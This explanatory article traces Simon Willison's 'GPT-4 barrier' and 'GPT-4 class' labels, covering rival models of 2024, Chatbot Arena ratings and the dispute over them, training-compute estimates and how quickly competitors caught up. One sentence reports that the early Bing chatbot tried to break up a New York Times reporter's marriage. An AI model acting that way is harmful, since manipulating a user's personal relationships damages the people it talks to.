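# The "GPT-4 barrier" and "GPT-4 class" models: Simon Willison's yardstick for 2023 and 2024

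## The GPT-4 barrier and how it was broken

The "GPT-4 barrier" is the programmer Simon Willison's name for the difficulty other AI companies had in matching GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. For about a year, no other company built a model as good. Willison and other writers called the rival models that eventually reached that level "GPT-4 class", and the label stayed in use after GPT-4 itself had dropped well down the rankings.

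Willison describes himself in *About me* as an independent open-source developer who co-created Django, a framework for building websites. He writes there that he has blogged since 2002 and coined "prompt injection", the usual name for attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads. Developers read him because he tries new models himself, often within days, and explains plainly what worked. The technology blogger John Gruber (2025) wrote that nobody was doing a better job of helping other people understand the field.

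### GPT-4 and its rivals in 2023

A language model is software trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, and to outside developers through a waiting list. Its best-known result was on a simulated bar exam, where it scored in around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in around the bottom tenth. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between the two models could be subtle in casual conversation, but it became clear when a task was complicated enough.

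OpenAI labelled this first version gpt-4-0314, after its date, so that developers could keep using it after updates. The company later replaced GPT-4 with newer models under similar names (GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024), so the meaning of "as good as GPT-4" depends on which version a rival model is compared with.

Some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it. In the week of the launch, Microsoft confirmed that the preview of its new Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023), which puts the start in early February. Willison recalled in *Open challenges for AI engineering* (2024) that this chatbot had tried to break up the marriage of the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, a story that made the paper's front page on 17 February.

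GPT-4 was a closed model, which customers used by sending text to a company's servers and getting an answer back. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training. Meta started a boom in open-weight models when it released Llama in February 2023. Within weeks, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had it running on a MacBook. In July, Meta released Llama 2, which businesses could use too. By the end of the year, hobbyists could run thousands of models at home, but none was close to GPT-4 in ability.

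That contrast bothered Willison. In his year-end review, *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, Willison (2023) argued that language models had turned out to be surprisingly easy to build. A few hundred lines of Python could train a basic one, and anyone with the right data and enough money for the chips could train a useful one. He named eleven organisations that had passed the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Yet nobody else had matched GPT-4, and in a section headed "We don't yet know how to build GPT-4", he could only guess that OpenAI had "substantial tricks" it had not shared.

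In its own account of the project, OpenAI emphasized engineering. The company had spent two years rebuilding its software for training models, had designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, and had learned to predict one measure of GPT-4's performance by extrapolating from training runs that used 10,000 times less computing power. OpenAI may also have had secret methods, but its account suggests that a rival could close part of its lead with time and money.

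In December, Willison thought a challenger to GPT-4 might be only weeks away. Google had announced Gemini Ultra with "big claims", but he could not test them because nobody outside Google could use the model yet. Mistral, a French company that had released its first model only in September, was also trying to beat GPT-4, and he thought highly of its record.

The word "barrier" does not appear in that review. Willison used it in March 2024, in the posts announcing that the barrier had been broken, but he did not explain what had worried him until the June 2024 keynote in which he also told the Bing story. He told the audience that GPT-4 had had no competition, and that he had wondered whether "only one group" would ever be able to produce and control models of that quality. The barrier was therefore partly a technical puzzle and partly a fear about monopoly. One rival model would be enough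 to settle the puzzle, but settling the fear would take several, from companies that do not depend on each other.

### The four models of March 2024

On 8 March 2024, Willison (2024) reported in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* that four companies had each released a model in the previous four weeks that scored near or above GPT-4 on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. He added that the "vibes" were good too, meaning how the models seemed to people who used them heavily. His evidence differed a lot from one model to the next.

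Google's Gemini 1.5, which Willison dated to 15 February, interested him mainly because it could do things GPT-4 could not. It could take in a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), nearly eight times the limit of GPT-4 Turbo, and it accepted video, which it processed as one still frame per second. *The killer app of Gemini Pro 1.5 is video* (2024) describes a test in which he filmed seven seconds of a bookshelf and asked Gemini for the titles. It produced a long list, which included a book almost completely hidden by a squirrel ornament and at least one that he did not own. The test is impressive, but it is weak evidence that Gemini equalled GPT-4 at ordinary work.

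Mistral Large came out on 26 February. Willison judged that it might not quite outperform GPT-4 but was "clearly in the same class". He did not report testing it himself, and much of his enthusiasm for Mistral came from its smaller open models, one of which ran on his phone.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus followed on 4 March. Willison (2024) noted that day that Anthropic's published scores consistently beat GPT-4's, which no other model had managed. Four days later he reported that people he knew who evaluated models closely were calling Opus the first model to clearly beat GPT-4. He had made it his own default for several kinds of work, especially code, after it gave perfect working answers to several complicated prompts for which GPT-4 had produced broken JavaScript. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* tested the model on a fixed series of challenges and found that it matched GPT-4 but had no major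 new abilities.

The weakest case is Inflection-2.5, announced on 7 March by the company behind the chatbot Pi. Willison admitted that he had found Pi a little gimmicky, and he relied on the company's benchmark results and a recommendation from Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor whose judgement of models he trusted. In a shorter post the same day, Willison (2024) quoted Inflection's statement that the model "approaches" GPT-4's performance, a claim of slightly less than equality, with 40% of the training compute. He remarked that he had not known GPT-4's compute was public knowledge, and said his conclusion depended on the claim holding up. Two weeks later Microsoft took over Inflection in what he called a sort-of acquisition, and he added a note that further models were unlikely.

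Of the four models, only Opus had both the scores and a record of beating GPT-4 when people outside Anthropic tried it. Opus alone was enough to resolve the technical puzzle. The other three mattered more for easing the fear of a monopoly. Each came from a different company, so even if one or two were overrated, OpenAI still had competition at GPT-4's level.

On 8 March 2024, Willison wrote that GPT-4 had been the best model for "more than a year", but it had been publicly available for 360 days, six short of a full year (2024 was a leap year). The phrase is accurate only if the count starts with the Bing preview, about thirteen months earlier, and he did not say he was counting from there. He had also rounded up in his December review, where he called GPT-4 almost a year old at nine and a half months. By June he was saying "almost a full year", which fits the dates.

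He also complained that none of the four models was open-weight. He supposed that most people wouldn't have the hardware to run them anyway, but after a year of enormous progress in open models, he was sad that the best models were still proprietary.

His other complaint was that, as far as he could tell, none of the four companies had been open about its training data. This did not surprise him, because lawsuits had begun. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over unlicensed use of its articles in the last week of December. He doubted that a model trained only on public-domain or licensed text, which he called a "vegan model", could compete with GPT-4, though he said he would love to be wrong. He objected to the secrecy partly for a practical reason. People who know what went into a model can better guess which tasks it will do well, and without that knowledge, he wrote, users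 were "reading tea leaves".

### From four rivals to eighteen organisations

OpenAI gave up its opening slot at the AI Engineer World's Fair in June 2024, and the organisers asked Willison to fill it with less than a day's notice. He told the audience of developers that OpenAI no longer had the best available model. He now grouped three models at the top: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. He said Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were competing at that level, with several more organisations "within spitting distance".

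Willison had dropped two companies from his March list: Inflection, for the reason already given, and Mistral, without explanation. He had added Meta on the strength of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. This was generous, since in the same talk he put that model only "at the edge" of the GPT-4 class. He also pointed to open models from Nvidia, Cohere and the Chinese organisations Alibaba and DeepSeek. These models had begun to appear on the second page of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between two anonymous models' answers.

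Six months later, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) declared the barrier "comprehensively broken" and said he was relieved. Eighteen organisations, including OpenAI, now had models ranked above the original GPT-4. He judged Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released that December, to be GPT-4 class, along with a coding model Alibaba had released in November. He could run the Llama model on a laptop he had bought in 2023. On Christmas Day DeepSeek published DeepSeek v3, which ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena, the highest of any openly licensed model, and had benchmark scores close to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that training a model that beat GPT-4 had been "a huge deal" in 2023 but was hardly notable by the end of 2024.

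That resolved his complaint about open weights in under ten months. His complaint about training data remained, and in the same review he still described what goes into these systems as an "undocumented and secret training set".

### Which model was first

Willison has given two answers about which model broke the GPT-4 barrier first. In March 2024 he relayed the verdict that Claude 3 Opus was the first model to clearly beat GPT-4. In December he named Gemini 1.5 Pro, "released in February", as the earliest of the rival models that outranked the original GPT-4. Both answers can be right, because matching a model is easier than clearly beating it. But there are earlier candidates than either, and the date for Gemini 1.5 Pro should be treated with some caution.

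| Date in 2024 | Event | Claim to be first |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January (reported) | A new Gemini Pro model in Google's Bard chatbot enters Chatbot Arena in second place | First rival above the original GPT-4 in users' votes |
| 8 February | Gemini Ultra goes on sale | First rival on general sale that an experienced tester judged equal to GPT-4 |
| 15 February | Gemini 1.5 Pro opens to a limited group | Willison's answer in December 2024 |
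| 4 March | Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus | First to beat GPT-4 consistently on published scores |
| 27 March (reported) | Claude 3 Opus passes GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena | First rival above the newest GPT-4 as well |
| 9 April | Gemini 1.5 Pro opens to developers in more than 180 countries | None, by this date |

Elsewhere in his December 2024 review, in a list of models that handle images and sound, Willison dated Gemini 1.5 Pro to April. Both dates have a basis. Google announced the model on 15 February in *Our next-generation model* (Pichai and Hassabis), which offered the version with the million-token window to "a limited group of developers and enterprise customers" in a private preview. Willison was using it by 21 February through Google's website for developers. (He says that Google is among the companies that often invite him to preview new models, and that he has accepted no payment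 from any of them except one fee from OpenAI for his time at a GPT-5 event.) Konzelmann and Li (2024) announced a public preview on 9 April and added the ability to understand audio. The next day, Willison (2024) noted in *Three major LLM releases in 24 hours (plus weeknotes)* that this "GPT-4 class model now has no waitlist". His statement in March that all four models had been "released to the public" was therefore too strong for Gemini 1.5, which people without an invitation could first use weeks after Mistral Large and Claude 3 Opus.

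Gemini Ultra is the more awkward omission. Willison had been waiting for this model in December, and it reached the public on 8 February, when *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced a $19.99-a-month subscription in more than 150 countries. Mollick had been using it for over a month by then. In One Useful Thing's *Google's Gemini Advanced*, he called it "clearly a GPT-4 class model", roughly equal to GPT-4 overall, better at explanations and worse at code and some hard verbal tasks. Willison linked to that review the same day and described Ultra as "GPT-4 competitive" (Willison, 2024). Yet one month later he wrote that "four weeks ago" GPT-4 had been the undisputed champion, with no contenders. Four weeks earlier was 9 February, the day after Ultra went on sale.

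Willison never explained why he left Ultra off his list. Gemini 1.5 seems to have replaced it in his mind as Google's entry, since he was listing one model per company. Google was describing Gemini 1.5 as comparable in quality to Ultra while using less computing power, and the new model had more striking features. Ultra's quality is a less likely reason. The Understanding AI reviewer found that it lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo in a number of ways, but Willison included Mistral Large, which he judged slightly weaker than GPT-4.

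A new version of Gemini Pro, the tier below Ultra, may have broken the barrier even earlier by the test Willison applied in December 2024, a higher place on Chatbot Arena than the original GPT-4. The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) reports that on 26 January it went straight to second place, above the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and behind only GPT-4 Turbo. That result could easily change, because the gaps in the ranking are small and the model had only about 3,000 votes, against as many as 30,000 for the GPT-4 models. Willison did not mention it in either of his accounts.

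The same episode helps explain the headline "The king is dead", which Willison (2024) linked to on 27 March, when Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on the Arena "for the first time". A Google model had already passed the older versions of GPT-4 in January, but Opus was the first rival to rank above GPT-4 Turbo too. Its lead was small, and in the ranking that Willison showed his audience in June, Opus was back below the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

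On this evidence, Google was the first to match GPT-4. The safest date is 8 February 2024, when Gemini Ultra was on general sale and a tester who had used it for a month had found it equal to GPT-4. If 3,000 votes are enough evidence, the date moves back to January. Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March, has the best claim to being the first model to beat GPT-4.

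## What makes a model "GPT-4 class"

Willison never defined "GPT-4 class". Judging by how he used it, the label fits any model that seems about as capable as GPT-4 when people work with it, regardless of its size or who trained it. This leaves open which version of GPT-4 he meant. His evidence varied from model to model, and came from the multiple-choice test MMLU, votes at Chatbot Arena, and the hours that he and people he trusted had spent with a model.

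### Where the phrase came from

Willison was sorting models into classes before GPT-4 came out. On 11 March 2023, three days before its release, he reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) that he had run "a GPT-3 class language model" on his own laptop. It was a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. He put them in the same class because Meta said the smaller model was competitive with GPT-3. He was already using "class" to refer to ability rather than size, and relying on developers for some of the evidence.

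Mollick used the phrase "GPT-4 class" on 8 February 2024, in his review of Google's Gemini Advanced, the chatbot that ran on Gemini Ultra. Willison linked to the review that day but did not use the phrase. On 8 March he placed four models "in the same class as GPT-4", and the next day he quoted a remark by Mollick that contained the exact phrase. By April Willison was using it himself. Willison did not coin it, and Mollick may not have either, since he used it without explanation, as if readers would know what it meant.

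Mollick was stricter than Willison. In March 2024, One Useful Thing's *Which AI should I use?* named only three GPT-4 class models: GPT-4 itself, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Advanced. He described Inflection's model as "nearly" in the class, although Willison had counted it partly on Mollick's recommendation. Mollick also pointed to a practical sign of membership, which was that prompts written for one of the three models gave fairly similar results in the others.

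### Three meanings of the label

In its loosest sense, "GPT-4 class" meant close to GPT-4. Willison included Mistral Large on that basis, and in June 2024 he described Llama 3 70B as "verging on" the class.

In his December 2024 review, Willison counted the models that ranked above GPT-4-0314, the original version of GPT-4. This is the easiest of his standards to check because it is fixed.

In his June 2024 keynote, Willison seemed to use a higher standard. He classified GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as GPT-4 class, then called them the best available models. By this standard, a model has to match OpenAI's newest version of GPT-4, so it could drop out of the class when OpenAI released a better one. Willison did not apply this standard consistently. By December he was giving the label to models he could run on a laptop, even though OpenAI was already selling o1, a stronger model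 that works through a problem at length before answering.

### MMLU and "vibes"

In the keynote, Willison compared models on a chart he had adapted from one by Karina Nguyen, which plotted each model's MMLU score against its price per million tokens. He picked out three groups. The best models were close together, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring slightly higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash were much cheaper but scored lower, and he judged them "not quite GPT-4 class". GPT-3.5 Turbo was on its own. It cost more than the cheap models and scored well below them.

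Willison then criticized MMLU, the four-year-old benchmark behind his chart. He showed the audience one of its questions, about a type of supernova, to argue that the test was basically a bar trivia quiz. Nothing he did with language models required that kind of knowledge. He used MMLU because it was the only benchmark for which every developer reliably published a score.

Gemini Ultra shows why MMLU alone could not settle whether a model was GPT-4 class. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in December 2023 that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on the test, which covers 57 subjects, against GPT-4's 86.4%. By that measure, Gemini Ultra passed the barrier two months before the public could use it. Willison, who wanted more than scores, did not accept that it had. Lambert (2024), in *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s*, also looked beyond scores. He expected open models to match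 GPT-4's published results within the year, but he treated performance in conversation as a separate matter.

Willison put more trust in how a model felt in use. In his 2023 review, he wrote that he had to work with a model for a few weeks before he had a good sense of its strengths, which limited how many he could judge. He called this "Vibes Based Development" and hoped the field would move beyond it in 2024.

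Experienced testers can also disagree. Mollick thought Gemini Advanced was roughly equal to GPT-4, but Understanding AI's *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced* found no task on which the model clearly beat ChatGPT. The two reviewers gave it different tasks, and a judgment based on vibes depends heavily on which tasks the tester cares about.

### How Chatbot Arena measures vibes

Chatbot Arena gets around the limits of a single tester by pooling the votes of thousands. As Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, explained when they launched it, the site reveals the names of the two competing models only after a visitor has voted. It then turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win:

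P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead raises it to about 76%, according to a worked example from the University at Buffalo. Only the gap between the ratings matters, so a rating of 1200 is meaningful only when compared with another model's.

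Chess ratings give extra weight to recent games because players improve. A fixed version of a language model does not improve, so in December 2023 the Arena's organisers switched to a method that fits one rating per model to the whole history of votes, counting a tie as half a win. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the change and gave the versions of GPT-4 separate ratings for the first time. The formula gives the following predictions from those ratings.

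| Comparison, December 2023 | Gap in points | Predicted share of votes for the first model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (1217) and GPT-4-0314 (1201) | 16 | 52% |
| GPT-4-0314 (1201) and GPT-4-0613, its June update (1152) | 49 | 57% |
| GPT-4-0314 (1201) and Claude 2.1 (1118) | 83 | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1217) and Claude 2.1 (1118) | 99 | 64% |

Claude 2.1 was the highest-rated rival that LMSYS listed in that post. Voters could be expected to prefer it to OpenAI's best model in more than a third of match-ups, at a time when Willison was writing that nobody knew how to build GPT-4. The barrier looks lower in these ratings than in his account, probably because many visitors ask casual questions that either model can handle.

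The version of GPT-4 used for comparison also matters. Voters rated the June update below the original, which surprised LMSYS. The group suggested that the mix of users might have changed, or that the original might have avoided comparison with newer models because the site had retired it in June. LMSYS put the original back, collected 1,000 new votes, and found that it still rated higher. For several months of 2023, the newest GPT-4 was therefore easier to match than the first one.

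### Eighteen organisations above the original GPT-4

At the end of 2024, Willison counted 70 models ranked above GPT-4-0314 on the Arena, from 18 organisations. Five were Chinese (Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and 01 AI). Seven were prominent American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia). The other six were Mistral, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Reka AI, NexusFlow and Princeton.

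Since the list includes OpenAI, the number of rivals is 17. The list also mixes organisations that trained a model from scratch with any that adapted someone else's. Nvidia had at least trained a large model of its own, Nemotron-4 340B, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates took nearly as much computing power as GPT-4. NexusFlow is a small start-up and Princeton a university, so their entries were probably adaptations of open models from larger companies, and excluding them would leave 15 rivals. The distinction matters for Willison's fear of a monopoly, because anyone who adapts an open model still depends on a company willing to publish one.

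*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raised a more serious challenge to the count in April 2025. It examined about two million Arena votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, a period that covers all of Willison's count. It found that the Arena had let a few companies, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. If a company tests enough near-identical models, one of them will score well by luck. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

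Singh and colleagues also found that the organisers had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, though they officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old contests against old opponents. LMSYS had noticed the same weakness in GPT-4-0314's rating, and this was the model against which Willison measured all the others.

The researchers had a stake in the result, which they disclosed. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than proprietary models.

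The organisers, by then called LMArena, disputed much of the paper. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, under a policy published in March 2024. LMArena dismissed a simulation suggesting gains of 100 points or more, saying the researchers had chosen its key parameter arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It still promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

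By the formula above, an 11-point gain would turn an even contest into a 52% win rate, so it would lift a model past GPT-4-0314 only if the two were already level. A 100-point gain could lift a clearly weaker model past it. But 14 of the 18 organisations on Willison's list are not among the four that the researchers singled out for heavy private testing. A few organisations near the bottom may not deserve their places, but cherry-picking cannot explain most of the list.

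The possibility that developers were shaping their models to please voters is harder to rule out. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the result does not carry over to human votes. That is a fair objection to the number, but the worry remains, and Meta had just illustrated it. In early April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick rose quickly to second place, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the Arena version may have been "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the model available to the public.

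Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that he had already become suspicious of the Arena because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used most, ranked only 20th. He thought voters favoured bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. He found the paper "quite salty" but was more disappointed by LMArena's replies on Twitter, which did not address cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote beside each top model showing how many versions the developer had tried and how the other versions had scored.

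### The hard case: Llama 3.3 on a laptop

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is a better test of the label than any of the large commercial models because it is so much smaller. Willison (2024) called it "genuinely GPT-4 class" in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop* on 9 December 2024, two days after he first ran it on a MacBook Pro with 64GB of memory. He had assumed that anything as useful as GPT-4 would need many times more resources.

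The model only just fitted in the laptop's memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140GB, so Willison used quantized copies, which store each parameter less precisely to save space. The first was a 42GB download, or a little under five bits per parameter. It used up all the laptop's memory and crashed the machine, but ran properly after he closed his browser and code editor. A second copy, in a format designed for Apple computers, produced 8.7 tokens a second and took about 83 seconds to answer his standard request for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. It drew an oval with eyes next to a heap of grey circles, which Willison said was not the worst attempt he had seen.

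The model did better on other tasks. It wrote a working web page that displays a YouTube video's thumbnails in one attempt, though Willison preferred a version he had developed with Claude. He also checked scores on LiveBench, tests designed so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. Llama 3.3 averaged 49.78, almost the same as the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (49.83) and above Claude 3 Opus (48.51), which had been his favourite model for months. The newest GPT-4o scored 50.64.

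On those averages, Llama 3.3 comes close to meeting even the strictest meaning of the label. Willison gave two reasons for caution. The model had the highest score of all on following instructions, which probably raised its average. The scores were also for the full-sized model, and the copies on his laptop were likely to do somewhat worse. He did not measure how much worse, so the claim in his headline is based on the full-sized model's score and a few trials of the laptop copies.

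Willison also did not test how much the model knew. A smaller model may well match a larger one at reasoning but remember fewer facts. His evidence of its knowledge was thin. The model knew the names of YouTube's thumbnail files, and it addressed a letter to the mayor of Half Moon Bay, California, to a woman who had left the post seven years earlier. He took the letter as a hint of "quite finely grained world knowledge", which is reasonable, although the model named the wrong mayor.

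### Ability or computing power

In *Scaling* (One Useful Thing, September 2024), Mollick proposed labels that tied ability to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. He called models with GPT-4's capability "Gen2" and said they took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and might cost $100 million or more to train. He named GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B as the five leading models, and described smaller relatives such as Llama 3.1 70B as "not quite as smart". He stressed that the labels were very rough and his own.

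Llama 3.3 70B is GPT-4 class by Willison's standard but falls below Mollick's range for training compute. A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how the parameters should change. If Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, as it did for its other Llama 3 models, the total is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, more than three times as much.

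Other evidence that GPT-4 class models needed GPT-4's compute is weaker than it looks. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Its figures for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both 1.6 × 10^25, come from this method, so using them as evidence of a link between scores and compute is partly circular. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the earlier Llama 3 model of the same size as Llama 3.3, the method gave 2.0 × 10^25, about the same as GPT-4, but the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24.

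Size is also a poor guide to whether a model is GPT-4 class. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that the leading models after GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had close to ten times fewer parameters.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer. By the estimates above, GPT-4 exceeds this threshold and Llama 3.3 does not, even though Willison put them in the same class. Regulators can calculate compute before anyone has used a model, but a growing number of capable models will fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

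Mollick recognized at the time that OpenAI's o1-preview complicated his classification. He thought it was probably Gen2 by training compute, yet it did far better than other Gen2 models in some narrow areas because it spent longer working on each answer. He also expected the generation after GPT-4 to need more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but not all the models that followed fit that threshold. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, one of the models he had in mind, but only 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though the GPT-4.5 estimate is less certain.

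## How quickly rivals caught up

Other companies took about a year to reach the level GPT-4 had in March 2023. It is harder to say whether they also caught up in 2024 with the best model available at the time, since that standard kept rising, and Willison has given conflicting answers.

### Reaching GPT-4's original level

The table counts the months from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. The last column gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure that combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

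| Model | Date | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 11 | undisclosed | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | just under 12 | undisclosed | 126.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 23 July 2024 | 16 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | December 2024 | 21 | 6.3 × 10^24 | – |
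| DeepSeek V3 (open-weight) | 25 December 2024 | 21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 132.3 |

GPT-4's score comes from the May 2026 edition of the index and the others from Epoch AI's October 2025 edition, but the scores of most models from that period changed by less than a point between the two. GPT-4's score is so uncertain that its confidence interval, 121.5 to 134.0, includes every other score in the table. The index therefore does not show which rival caught up first.

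Open-weight models caught up with GPT-4 sooner than the 21-month figures suggest. Llama 3.1 405B matched it in July 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had come within about half a point in June. Of the later models, Llama 3.3 was notable because it fitted on Willison's laptop, and DeepSeek V3 scored well above GPT-4. The wait for a comparable model that runs on home hardware has since become shorter. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

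Counting from release dates also understates OpenAI's lead. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, which would be early August 2022. OpenAI therefore had the model for about 18 months before Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro. That figure overstates the lead, because Google must also have had its model for a while before announcing it.

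### When the frontier moved

The frontier hardly moved in the first half of 2024, so a company that matched GPT-4 had nearly matched the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster, rather than smarter. GPT-4o scored 128.4 on the ECI in May 2024, only about 2.5 points above the original GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June. That fits what Willison told his audience that month, that it was the best available model from any vendor.

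On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which scored 134.6, six points above OpenAI's best score four months earlier. The models that had caught up with GPT-4 were no longer at the frontier.

This helps explain why Willison later seemed to contradict himself. In *2025*, his review of the following year, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI had "remained the undisputed leader" throughout 2024, especially because of o1 and the preview of its successor, o3. He dated the loss of OpenAI's lead to 2025. But if his keynote was correct, OpenAI cannot have remained the undisputed leader through the summer of 2024. From September, "undisputed" is fair for hard problems in maths and logic, but at the end of that year his favourite model was still Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He admitted that he had taken a while to see what reasoning was useful for, because the early demonstrations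 used puzzles he never needed to solve.

As evidence for 2025, Willison lists areas where OpenAI had strong competition. Google had the better image model, and many developers rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 very slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex for programming. Chinese companies' open-weight models had overtaken OpenAI's. In December 2025, OpenAI declared a "Code Red" in response to Google's Gemini 3 and delayed other projects. The ECI scores suggest why, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5 in November, nearly four points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenAI drew level about three weeks later with GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7.

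Rivals copied o1 much faster than they had matched GPT-4. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, just under ten weeks after o1-preview. Eight days later, Alibaba released one that Willison could run on his own machine, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek published the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Investors panicked, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value.

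R1 came close to o1 but did not match it. Cloutier and colleagues scored models on a set of reasoning tests, with the best result on each test set to 100, and found R1 12.1 points short. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an update in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. So o1's lead lasted a little over four months if coming close counts as catching up, or eight and a half months if a rival has to match it. OpenAI had released o3 before that update, so the update did not put DeepSeek at the frontier.

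### Why it was possible

Willison guessed in 2023 that OpenAI was keeping some important tricks to itself. If it was, rivals could match GPT-4 without them. Meta reached GPT-4's level with Llama 3.1 405B by using nearly twice GPT-4's estimated training compute, which suggests that a company could make up for missing tricks by training with more of it.

OpenAI's o1 is a better test of how long a method stays secret. OpenAI partly concealed its new method by showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning, but competitors had working imitations within weeks.

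DeepSeek V3 is the best evidence that training had become more efficient. Willison reported that DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU hours to train it (a GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour), while Meta used 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which scored slightly worse. He suggested that American export controls had led to some very effective optimisations. DeepSeek trained on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for China with slower connections between chips to satisfy those controls.

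The elevenfold difference arose mainly because DeepSeek's model needed far fewer operations; better use of the chips explains little of it. Dividing Epoch AI's compute estimates by the GPU hours gives about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour for both companies. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. DeepSeek V3 has 685 billion, but it is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of them, about 37 billion, on each token. That is about an eleventh of Llama's number, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text.

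The well-known $5.576 million cost of DeepSeek V3 is its GPU hours multiplied by $2, a rate at which Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. The figure covers only chip rental for the training run. It leaves out salaries, data collection, earlier experiments and failed attempts, and the development of R1, although DeepSeek used an R1 model to write some of V3's training data. Repeating the work from scratch would therefore cost well over $6 million.

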